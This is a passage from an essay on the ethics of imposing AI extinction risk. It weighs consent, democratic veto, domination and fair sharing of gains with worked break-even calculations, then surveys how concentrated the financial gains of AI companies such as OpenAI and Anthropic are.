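Another commenter, habryka, argued that the choice of perspective determines the answer. If only living people matter and only AI can offer them very long lives, then of course they should gamble heavily on AI. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not call this perspective the correct one, only a possible part of a more plausible view. He replied to habryka that it can be useful to work out the implications of a position that philosophers take seriously. He told a different commenter that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high.

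Bostrom also told habryka that real political decisions usually have an even narrower basis, since voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. If so, that weakens the case that AI's gains would reach most of the people it endangers. If rich countries care little about a girl in an Azerbaijani village, she has less reason to expect them to send her the therapies.

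Häggström's remaining complaint is that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. When Kulveit raised a version of the surgery objection, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks and benefits could inform it. A heart patient can still refuse the operation after reading the analysis, but the girl could not refuse superintelligence, because launching it would affect everyone at once.

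## The view that sharing the gains cannot replace consent

Some critics would object to AI companies' conduct even if the village girl were certain to receive the therapies. They hold that imposing a risk of death on people can wrong them, even if they receive a generous share of the gains, because nobody asked for their consent.

Häggström's taxi driver asks the passengers before trying to jump the opening bridge. Suppose another driver jumps without asking, lands safely and gives each passenger $200,000. If a life is worth $10 million, the 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $100,000, so each passenger's net prospects before the jump were about plus $98,000. If the driver also receives $200,000, nobody envies anyone. The jump passes both tests of fairness, yet many passengers would be angry that the driver had gambled with their lives without permission.

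Häggström mentions two other differences between the taxi and the release of a new AI model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, and the stakes are much larger, with eight billion lives in danger but also much more to gain than five minutes. He thinks all the differences give AI companies a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. That is doubtful for the larger gains, which would normally count in favour of taking a risk, although they do not give the companies anyone's permission to take it.

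### The trouble with giving everyone a veto

Informed consent in medicine means that a doctor explains a treatment and the patient may refuse it. Häggström doubts that this idea suits projects that affect whole societies, because a single refusal would stop them. Even if one person in a million objected to superintelligence, 8,000 people would object, so requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. The same rule would stop most dams and airports, and Häggström expects that technological progress would stop too.

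If a refusal does not stop the project, those who refuse face the danger anyway. Häggström reports Hansson's view that this should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Similarly, a majority vote among patients on a hospital ward could hardly count as one patient's consent to an operation.

Critics of AI could limit the veto to projects that might kill everyone, so that it would not block the dams. But a veto also affects people who want the project. The man of eighty-five who hopes for a treatment against ageing might die because a stranger refused, and nobody would have asked for his consent either. A defender of the veto can reply that old age, not the stranger, would kill him, while an AI company creates a new danger. That distinction matters a great deal to people who believe in a right not to be exposed to risk, but it makes no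 difference in Bostrom's calculation, which counts years of life whatever the cause of death.

Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democracy. He expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nobody dies, and he considers it an injustice to go ahead without clear democratic consent. Getting that consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

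Two months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreed with this and 5% supported the status quo. This is good evidence that the public has not consented yet. But answering a poll differs from voting on a particular project after a long public debate, and opinions might change if people came to expect cures for their own diseases.

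Even a real vote would not secure everyone's consent. If 60% of the world's population voted for superintelligence, the other 3.2 billion people would face the danger against their will. The girl in Azerbaijan would have no vote in an American election. Democracies accept outvoting some people partly because the losers can campaign to reverse the decision. Nobody could reverse an extinction, so a narrow majority has a weaker claim to decide this question than to set a tax rate.

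### A right that would forbid making toast

Many people who object to unrequested risks believe that everyone has a right not to be exposed to them. If this right were absolute, it would lead to Hansson's society of stalemates, which philosophers also call the problem of paralysis. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast. The toaster has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but the neighbour surely has no right to forbid its use.

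One response is to limit the right to risks above a threshold. Smith discusses two problems with this, besides the difficulty of choosing the number. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Someone picks a revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, points it at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The risk is 1 in 600,000, so this would not infringe the neighbour's right, though anyone watching could justifiably use force to prevent it.

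The other problem is that a threshold can favour spreading danger over many people. A man with a toxic chemical could dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. Or he could dump it in a river, where a million people would each face a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. Only the neighbour's risk exceeds the threshold, but if the risks are independent, dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

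Another response is to treat every risk as an infringement of rights but allow it if the person responsible pays compensation or has good enough reasons. Paying for every infringement would be impractical, since each driver would owe a tiny sum to every pedestrian they passed. Paying only those who are later harmed would be easier, but it cannot work for extinction because no one would be left to compensate. If good reasons are enough without payment, one person's wish for toast must outweigh the rights of everyone on the street. Smith doubts that rights can count for so little, a problem known as the "cheapening of rights".

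These puzzles help AI companies less than they may seem to. A 5% risk is 25,000 times the threshold in the revolver example. The river problem does not arise either, because if everyone would die together, each person's risk equals the chance that anyone dies. A right against serious risks may be hard to define in borderline cases and still clearly cover a 5% chance of extinction.

Smith proposes measuring some risks by how normal the harm would be instead of how probable it is. If the revolver kills the neighbour, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. A fatal toaster fire does need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith holds that people have a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to them a fairly normal result, however improbable.

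This could be useful for AI, since nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. If developers built a superintelligence without solving alignment and it killed everyone, Häggström would presumably see little that needed explaining. Someone who trusted the developers' precautions would want to know which precautions had failed. The two would still disagree about how well alignment works, but they could argue about it without first agreeing on a probability.

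Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, limits the right in another way. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk of serious harm without sufficient reasons, but everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some risks would restrict people's freedom too much, while general permission for others would do too much damage to people's well-being. Making toast presumably poses the first kind of risk and building superintelligence the second, since few people would lose much freedom if nobody could build it.

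Building superintelligence would then require sufficient reason, and its defenders would cite the lives it could save. Whether that reason is sufficient is disputable, and having a reason is different from having permission. Limiting the right in this way avoids paralysis but makes consent less important, so people who insist on consent need another argument for it.

### Danger at someone else's discretion

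Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) offer such an argument in *Dominating Risk Impositions*. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Republicans call this condition domination.

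Maheshwari and Nyholm apply the idea to residents of Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars in 2018. One car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his parents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part. Companies had moved such tests from California to Arizona because the rules were looser there, and nothing required them or the state to consult residents. In another case, in 2020, contractors sent janitors to clean Amazon offices in San Francisco without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the rooms.

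On this account, the parents and the janitors have a complaint even if no car hits anyone and nobody falls ill. Their complaint is that other people could decide, more or less at will and with little consequence for themselves, how much danger the parents and janitors faced. The complaint is stronger if the people in danger cannot easily leave. A swimmer who distrusts a coach can find another, but a janitor may have to give up a job, and someone who dislikes the risk of extinction from AI cannot go anywhere to avoid it.

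Equal exposure does not prevent domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe two drunk drivers who endanger each other on the same road, and think that each dominates the other. With AI, unlike in the drivers' case, the power is one-sided. The head of an AI company would die in the same catastrophe as the girl, but only the company head has any say in whether to risk it.

Some of the people with this power are uneasy about it. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2025) reported that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making such decisions and wanted more regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who puts much of the blame on governments, told reporters that letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth was "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune,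 2026).

AI companies do not have wholly unchecked power, since governments can restrict them. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, which fits this case well because an American voter has a weak and indirect check on a company in San Francisco, while the girl has none.

A payment does little to change this. Suppose the company sends her $1,000 a year but still decides alone how much danger she will face next year. She is richer, but the company has as much power over her life as before. If it can also stop the payments, she may be more dependent on it than she was. Shares with voting rights would give her some control, but only because of the votes. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore want people at risk to take part in the decisions, and they want institutions that can hold the decision makers to account. They leave open which procedures would work. They would also add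 to Hansson's criterion for acceptable risks a requirement that the system not involve domination.

An obvious objection is that this view condemns too much. People who throw a frisbee in a park put others at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that any domination in such cases is a reason against playing, but that the benefits can outweigh it. They do not think the possible benefits of self-driving cars outweigh the parents' complaint, but they give no general method for weighing benefits against domination. A defender of AI could argue that centuries of extra life would outweigh a great deal of domination. The girl would still have a complaint that her payment did not resolve, but it might not be enough to rule out the project.

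### Whether good terms can stand in for agreement

People who judge risks and benefits as one package can reply that consent matters mainly because it protects people from bad deals. If a deal is so good that almost anyone would take it, asking people first adds little. For example, few people object when doctors operate on unconscious patients who would surely want treatment.

Hayenhjelm accepts that compensation can turn a risk people would refuse into one they would agree to, but argues that knowing people's preferences is not enough to presume their consent. A voter who has read only one candidate's policies may prefer that candidate for the moment, but nobody may cast her vote for her, because she is entitled to judge when she knows enough. The girl might likewise favour superintelligence after hearing about the therapies and change her mind after hearing about the danger. Doctors presume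 an unconscious patient's consent because the patient cannot answer, whereas the girl can.

Hayenhjelm also imagines a bully who keeps violating someone's rights and pays in full each time. The philosopher Peter Railton called compensation of this kind "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm thinks compensation can repair a wrong by itself, but only if it expresses sincere regret and an intention to respect the person's rights in future. An AI company that pays the villagers while training a more dangerous model cannot sincerely express either. So a payment in advance may make the risk a good deal for them, but on this view it cannot by itself justify imposing the risk.

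The package view's better argument about votes is that agreement does not make bad terms fair. Suppose the three passengers in the speeding van are so short of money that they accept $20 each, while the driver keeps the rest of a $1 million bonus. They have agreed, but the driver has taken advantage of their poverty. Some of the janitors likewise kept working in dangerous conditions because they were afraid of losing their jobs. A majority can also impose bad terms on everyone else. If 51% of the world voted to build superintelligence and keep the therapies for themselves, the other 49% would face the danger and get none of the benefits.

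Defenders of consent may answer, plausibly, that a desperate person's agreement is not free. But to decide whether an agreement was free, we then have to look at what people were offered and what they would have had otherwise, which is much of what the package view already examines. The terms also depend on consent, since people who can refuse usually get better ones.

### Not asked, not paid and in too much danger

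Critics of AI companies often complain together that nobody asked the people in danger, that most of them will get nothing and that the risk is too high. These are separate complaints with different remedies. A company that promised everyone an equal share of the profits from a machine with a 20% chance of killing them would address only the complaint about money. If a large majority of the world voted to switch on a dangerous and pointless machine, its owners would have democratic permission, but switching it on would still be indefensible. If an AI system had a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be less than 0.01. Few people would then mind that nobody had asked them, though they might still want a share of the gains.

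Häggström discusses the acceptable level of risk separately from consent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give a figure, but his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

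Even a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that number very seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He also warns against applying a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 of them. Anyone asking the public for permission would therefore have to ask about the whole series, since a voter who accepts a 2% risk once has not agreed to take it 35 times.

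The Future of Life Institute's statement lists safety and public support as conditions for lifting the ban, but it does not require that the gains be shared. Someone could sign it without caring who gets rich from AI, and a person who wants the profits divided among everyone could still oppose the ban.

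## Whether equal exposure hides unequal prospects

An equal chance of dying in an AI catastrophe can be a good gamble for one person and a bad one for another, depending on what each gains if things go well. Suppose a founder of an AI company, a shareholder, an office worker and a farmer each have 40 years left to live, and advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing all four at once. If it goes well, each gains the equivalent of extra years at their current quality of life, whether through longer life, better health or more money: 20 years for the founder, 8 for the shareholder, 2 for the worker and 0.2, or about ten weeks, for the farmer.

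If *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *B* is what a person gains when AI goes well, then

net prospects = (1 − *p*) × *B* − 40*p*.

For the founder this is 0.95 × 20 − 2, or 17 years. Setting net prospects to zero gives

break-even risk = *B* / (*B* + 40).

| Person | Gain if AI goes well | Net prospects at 5% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20 years | +17 | 33% |
| Shareholder | 8 years | +5.6 | 17% |
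| Office worker | 2 years | −0.1 | 4.8% |
| Farmer | 0.2 years | −1.81 | 0.5% |

All four face the same danger and would each lose 40 years, but the founder could accept 67 times as much risk as the farmer before the expected loss exceeded the expected gain.

### How the total depends on who is counted

The four net prospects add up to about plus 20.7 years, or more than five years each on average. But one person in four is not an AI founder. In a group of a hundred with 1 founder, 9 shareholders, 40 workers and 50 farmers, the total is

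17 + 9 × 5.6 − 40 × 0.1 − 50 × 1.81 = −27.1 years.

Nobody's prospects have changed, but the project now does more harm than good in expectation, and ninety of the hundred people lose by it.

The mix of people also affects whether sharing the gains could help. At a 5% risk, a person needs a gain of about 2.1 years to break even. In the group of four, the founder could bring the worker and the farmer up to that level by giving away about two years' worth of benefit, and would keep 18. In the group of a hundred, bringing every worker and farmer up to that level would take about 99 years' worth, but the founder and shareholders together have only 71 to spare. This assumes that a year given up by one person is a year gained by another, which is often false because a sum of money the founder would hardly miss could greatly improve a farmer's life.

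### The verdict of each view

On the separate-questions view, the risk is shared equally in both groups, and it would still be shared equally at 50%. Someone who holds this view could still object that a 5% risk is far too high for anyone, or that ten weeks is too little for the farmer to gain from such a powerful technology. These are separate complaints, and neither depends on the farmer's net prospects.

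The project fails the mutual advantage test in both groups, because the worker and the farmer lose on balance. The worker's net loss is only about five weeks, so a slightly better offer would make up for it, but the farmer's is nearly two years.

It also fails the no-envy test, because everyone else would prefer the founder's larger gain at the same risk. Equal shares would remove the envy. In the group of four, each person would get 7.55 years and have net prospects of about plus 5.2, which passes both tests. In the group of a hundred, each would get only 1.82 years, and their prospects would be about 0.27 worse than without AI. A person who cares most about the worst off would therefore share the gains equally in the small group and reject the project in the large one.

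Ex ante contractualists could reach a different verdict on the hundred. They compare individual complaints without adding them up. The founder would lose 17 years in expectation under a ban, while each farmer would lose 1.81 under the project, so the founder has the strongest complaint, however many farmers there are. A contractualist might answer that a wish for more wealth counts for less than a wish not to be killed, but that answer is harder to defend if the founder's 20 years are extra years of life. The farmers could still reject any terms that gave them only ten weeks when the founder could easily give more.

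People who judge by total expected gains would approve the project for the four and reject it for the hundred. To defend it in the larger group, they would have to argue that the risk is lower or that ordinary people gain more. Bostrom in effect argues the second by assuming in his model that the therapies reach every survivor.

The sums don't settle the matter for someone who insists on consent, but they suggest how people might vote. If everyone voted in their own interest, the four would split evenly and the hundred would reject AI by 90 votes to 10. But the founder and shareholders could win a majority of 51 by offering all forty workers and one farmer about six years' worth of benefits. The other 49 farmers would then face the same danger as before, on no better terms.

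### Who decides and what risk they would accept

The people with the most to gain can accept the highest risk, and they often decide whether to take it. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of about 10–25% for an AI catastrophe while their companies continue developing AI. Someone with the founder's break-even risk of 33% could believe those estimates and still expect to gain, so continuing is not necessarily a sign of insincerity or recklessness. At a 10% risk, the founder would expect a net gain of 14 years, while the worker would expect a net loss of 2.2 years and the farmer a net loss of 3.8.

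Caring about humanity may not change such a decision. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace describes a person who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. The person thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing it matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by much more than that, so they deploy the model.

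Customers have similar incentives. In another of Grace's examples, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that such systems are slowly disempowering humanity, but one purchase adds very little to the problem, so saving $9,900 seems worth it. Grace adds that the harm may come decades later, and that people usually care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now.

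The invented example shows roughly how much a founder would have to care about others to hold back. In the group of a hundred, the other 99 people together lose 44.1 years in expectation. A founder who valued each of those years at a third of one of their own would count the loss as 14.7 years, less than their personal gain of 17, and would go ahead. With eight billion people in similar proportions, even very slight concern for each stranger would outweigh the founder's gain if the founder added it all up. But few people reason this way. AI Impacts points out that people rarely give large amounts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

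Competition makes the mismatch worse. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that goes faster gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning a commercial prize, but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

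The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. It suggests that companies could greatly reduce the danger by slowing down together, and Gan finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less. But the common speed limit is set to benefit the companies, without counting losses to anyone else. Even its 6% risk is above the worker's break-even risk and twelve times the farmer's. An agreement among AI companies could therefore be excellent for them and much better for everyone than a race, yet still leave most people worse off than they would be without advanced AI.

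### What money is worth to a founder and a farmer

There is a good argument that the founder should be the most cautious of the four. Rich people already live well, so more money adds little to their lives, but they would lose a great deal by dying early. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for a chance at much higher living standards.

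His argument uses the value of a year of life, *v*, measured in years of a person's own consumption. In the United States a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. For another year of life, richer people would pay a larger multiple of their annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, *v* rises by 1 whenever consumption is multiplied by about 2.7. A founder with *v* = 13 would consume about 1,100 times the American average, or $44 million a year.

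With this kind of utility, *v* is also the welfare a person gets from one year at their present income. Multiplying the income by *m* adds ln(*m*) to the welfare of each year. Over 40 years, the increase is therefore worth

40 × ln(*m*) / *v*

years of present-quality life. If AI made the founder's income ten times larger, that would be worth about 7.1 years. A 20% raise for a worker with *v* = 6 would be worth about 1.2 years. The founder would receive about 49,000 times as much extra money as the worker but only about 13 times as much extra welfare. Measured in years of each person's own life, the founder's gain would be only about six times as large. Concentrated money is thus less concentrated welfare.

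The original example therefore seems to overstate the founder's gain. A gain of 7.1 years rather than 20 would lower the founder's break-even risk from 33% to 15%. Money alone would be worth 20 years only if it multiplied an already enormous income by about 665. Most of the 20 years would have to come from longer or healthier life, or from things the formula leaves out, such as power and fame, which may well matter more to a founder than another $100 million.

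Now suppose the farmer lives on $800 a year, a fiftieth of average American consumption. The farmer's *v* would be about 2.1, and a 20% raise would be worth 3.5 years. If AI raised everyone's income by 20%, the break-even risk would be about 8% for the farmer, 3% for the worker and 1.4% for the founder, which reverses their order. The founder would accept more risk than the farmer only if the founder's income more than tripled while the farmer's rose by 20%. So the mismatch between the people who decide and everyone else comes from very unequal income growth, or from gains other than money, rather than from wealth itself.

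Welfare may also level off faster than this as income rises, which greatly lowers the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model. One such curve, used by Jones, would make the founder's tenfold raise worth less than two days of life, and the founder would refuse a risk above about 1 in 8,500. But that curve also implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead. It may describe Americans reasonably well, but it is not useful for comparing founders with farmers in Malawi.

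Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does. When money loses value this quickly, Jones finds that a society should accept a 4.9% risk of extinction for growth of 10% a year, and 29% if AI also halved death rates. If founders and shareholders got effective treatments against ageing and farmers did not, they could again accept far more risk than farmers, even if extra money was worth little to them.

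### Changes that reverse a verdict

The next table shows the effect of changing one feature of the original example at a time. Figures are net prospects in years, and the last column gives the total for the group of a hundred.

| Case | Founder | Shareholder | Worker | Farmer | All hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, 5% risk | +17 | +5.6 | −0.1 | −1.81 | −27 |
| 20% risk | +8 | −1.6 | −6.4 | −7.84 | −654 |
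| 1% risk | +19.4 | +7.5 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +140 |
| 0.4% risk | +19.8 | +7.8 | +1.8 | +0.04 | +165 |
| Compared with waiting ten years | +2.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −148 |
| Compared with a rival's launch | +17.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +17 |
| Farmer gains 1 year | +17 | +5.6 | −0.1 | −1.05 | +11 |
| Farmer gains 3 years | +17 | +5.6 | −0.1 | +0.85 | +106 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. At that level, only the founder gains, and even the total for the original four people becomes negative. The total for the hundred turns positive once the risk falls below about 4.4%, but the project passes the mutual advantage test only below 0.5%, the farmer's limit. Spread over a century, a 0.5% risk would still be five times the Dutch ceiling for deaths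 from flooding. The envy remains at any probability because the gains stay unequal.

People may be much more cautious than these break-even risks imply. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 extra years of life and a solution to climate change. By the formula, the 20 extra years alone would justify a 33% risk. Some respondents may have been thinking of their children or of humanity's future, and answers to such an unfamiliar question are not very reliable. Still, a gap this large is a reason to treat the formula as an upper limit on the risk many people would accept. A founder as cautious as the half who refused would also refuse the 5% risk.

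In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. In the example, suppose that all four people live through the delay and then have 30 years left to lose, and that each loses a quarter of the gain by having ten fewer years to enjoy it. An immediate launch would leave the founder 2.2 years better off than waiting would, but the other three worse off. The shareholder would gain 5.6 years from an immediate launch compared with never having AI, but slightly more by waiting. The farmer would almost exactly break even after a delay, instead of losing 1.81 years.

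The founder may reply that waiting is impossible because a rival would launch anyway. Suppose the rival's system is just as dangerous and the founder, like the worker, would gain only 2 years from it. Launching first would then gain the founder 0.95 × 18, or 17.1, more years on average than letting the rival launch. The 40 years at stake don't affect this comparison, since the founder would risk them either way. Even if the risk were 40%, which would leave the founder 4 years worse off than in a world without AI, the founder would still gain almost 11 years by beating the rival.

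*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that the same cancellation can drive a whole race. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, whoever causes it, its size does not deter any competitor from deploying first, and rivals may all deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good. This result depends on assuming that the race has already started and that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

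Compared with a launch by a rival, the founder's launch benefits the founder and leaves nobody worse off. But as with the five racing companies, judging the race as a whole requires comparing it with a world in which nobody launches, and the worker and the farmer are still worse off than they would be in that world.

The gains could also be smaller or larger than the example assumes. In Chen's model, a household can end up consuming 25% less after an AI boom. For the worker, with logarithmic utility, that would be a loss of about 1.9 years even if AI went well, so no risk would be worth taking.

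If each farmer gained slightly more than 0.77 years, the total for the hundred would be positive, although all ninety workers and farmers would still be worse off. A defender of AI could then truthfully say that the expected gains exceeded the expected losses. At a 5% risk, a farmer would need to gain 2.1 years to break even. For someone living on $800 a year, a permanent raise of about 12%, or $93 a year, would be worth that much. The worker would need about $14,900 a year. At present nobody has promised farmers even the $93. They have a reason to ask for more, since they are so much cheaper to compensate only because they are poor.

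## How concentrated the gains from AI are

The gains in the example of the founder, shareholder, worker and farmer were invented. Real figures exist for some gains from AI, but they measure four different things: what companies earn, how much their shareholders gain, what users get from the products, and how fast countries grow. In late 2026 the shareholders' gains are very large and go to few people, although OpenAI and Anthropic still make operating losses. Many more people share the users' gains, but people in rich countries use AI the most.

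### Revenue, profit and share value

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying their latest month's sales by twelve, which would mean sales of about $4.2 billion in September. For the whole quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

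The adjusted loss leaves out some of the company's costs. One of them is $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Adding it back brings the loss to at least $13.5 billion. This pay is a gain for the employees who receive it. A company's spending can also make its chip suppliers and landlords richer, even when the company loses billions.

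Anthropic is closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter. Dina notes that the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales its cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Share value also differs because it depends on expected future profits. Suppose a bakery takes $100,000 a year and spends $110,000. It loses $10,000, but a buyer who expects it to eventually earn $80,000 a year might pay $1 million for it today. If the owner bought it for $200,000, she is now $800,000 richer on paper, though the bakery has never made a profit. Similarly, OpenAI is not yet profitable, but its investors are betting that it will be. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly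 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is 25 times its annualised revenue.

Spending on AI is also different from gaining from it, though the two are sometimes confused. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), citing Bloomberg's count. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. The commitments reflect how much the five companies expect to earn, but for now they are a cost to those companies and income for builders, power companies and chip makers. If the expected demand never comes, the five companies' shareholders will bear much of the loss.

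### Who owns the leading developers

After Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the offer price of $83 a share, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion. They had cost Amazon and Google roughly $51 billion, leaving a paper gain of almost $260 billion.

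Anthropic's largest investors also earn money by doing business with it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. So these investors may do well as suppliers even if Anthropic's profits turn out small.

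Neither Amazon nor Google has a vote in Anthropic. The company's seven founders own 12.6% of the shares but hold 50.1% of the voting power through a special share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Their combined stake was worth $139 billion at the offer price, without accounting for anything they have pledged to give away.

Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that Anthropic employees' shares and options were worth more than $270 billion at the end of the first day's trading. One outside estimate is that nearly all of the company's approximately 5,300 employees became millionaires, up to 2,800 now hold more than $10 million each, and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million.

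These fortunes depend on a share price that moves quickly. It fell 13% in one day, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. The company's total value is also uncertain. Fortune put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while Newsweek put it at $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price. The two figures must be based on different share counts, and the larger one probably includes options and other rights not yet converted into shares.

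OpenAI's ownership is unusual because a charity holds a large stake. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors. Its stake has probably shrunk since then, because in February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). That would give the new investors about 13% of the company and reduce the Foundation's stake to about 23%, unless it received more shares.

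Such a large charitable stake could spread the gains widely, but so far it has spread very little. The Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to further shares at the end of 2025, and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so this ratio may be a poor predictor of how much the Foundation will give later.

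### How far the shareholders' gains spread

The owners of AI companies include millions of people with modest savings. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) points out that others will come to own a little of the company through index funds and workplace pensions. Some of these people may not know that they own part of an AI company.

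But the amounts are small. In Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering, ordinary investors could buy at most about $16 billion of shares, or roughly 1.5% of the company. Pension savers who buy later also miss the rise from a few dollars a share to $83, which has already gone to the founders and early investors.

The richest 1% of Americans held 51% of stocks and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorer half held less than 1%, according to Federal Reserve data in Peck and Phillips (2026), *AI wealth effect*. The value of households' shares rose by about $10.7 trillion that quarter, the largest rise on record in dollars. Economists attribute much of the stock market's rise to AI, though no one can say exactly how much.

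Rich shareholders could share some of this by spending it, which would create work for other people. But Federal Reserve research that Peck and Phillips cite suggests that each extra dollar of stock market wealth adds only about one cent to spending. On that estimate, the $10.7 trillion rise would add about $107 billion. Meanwhile, many lower-income households owned few or no shares and were coping with falling real wages.

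The gap among the rich is also widening. The wealth of the top 0.1% of Americans has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket and AI company SpaceX listed its shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). Part of his fortune comes from rockets and cars, so not all of it is a gain from AI.

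### What users get beyond what they pay

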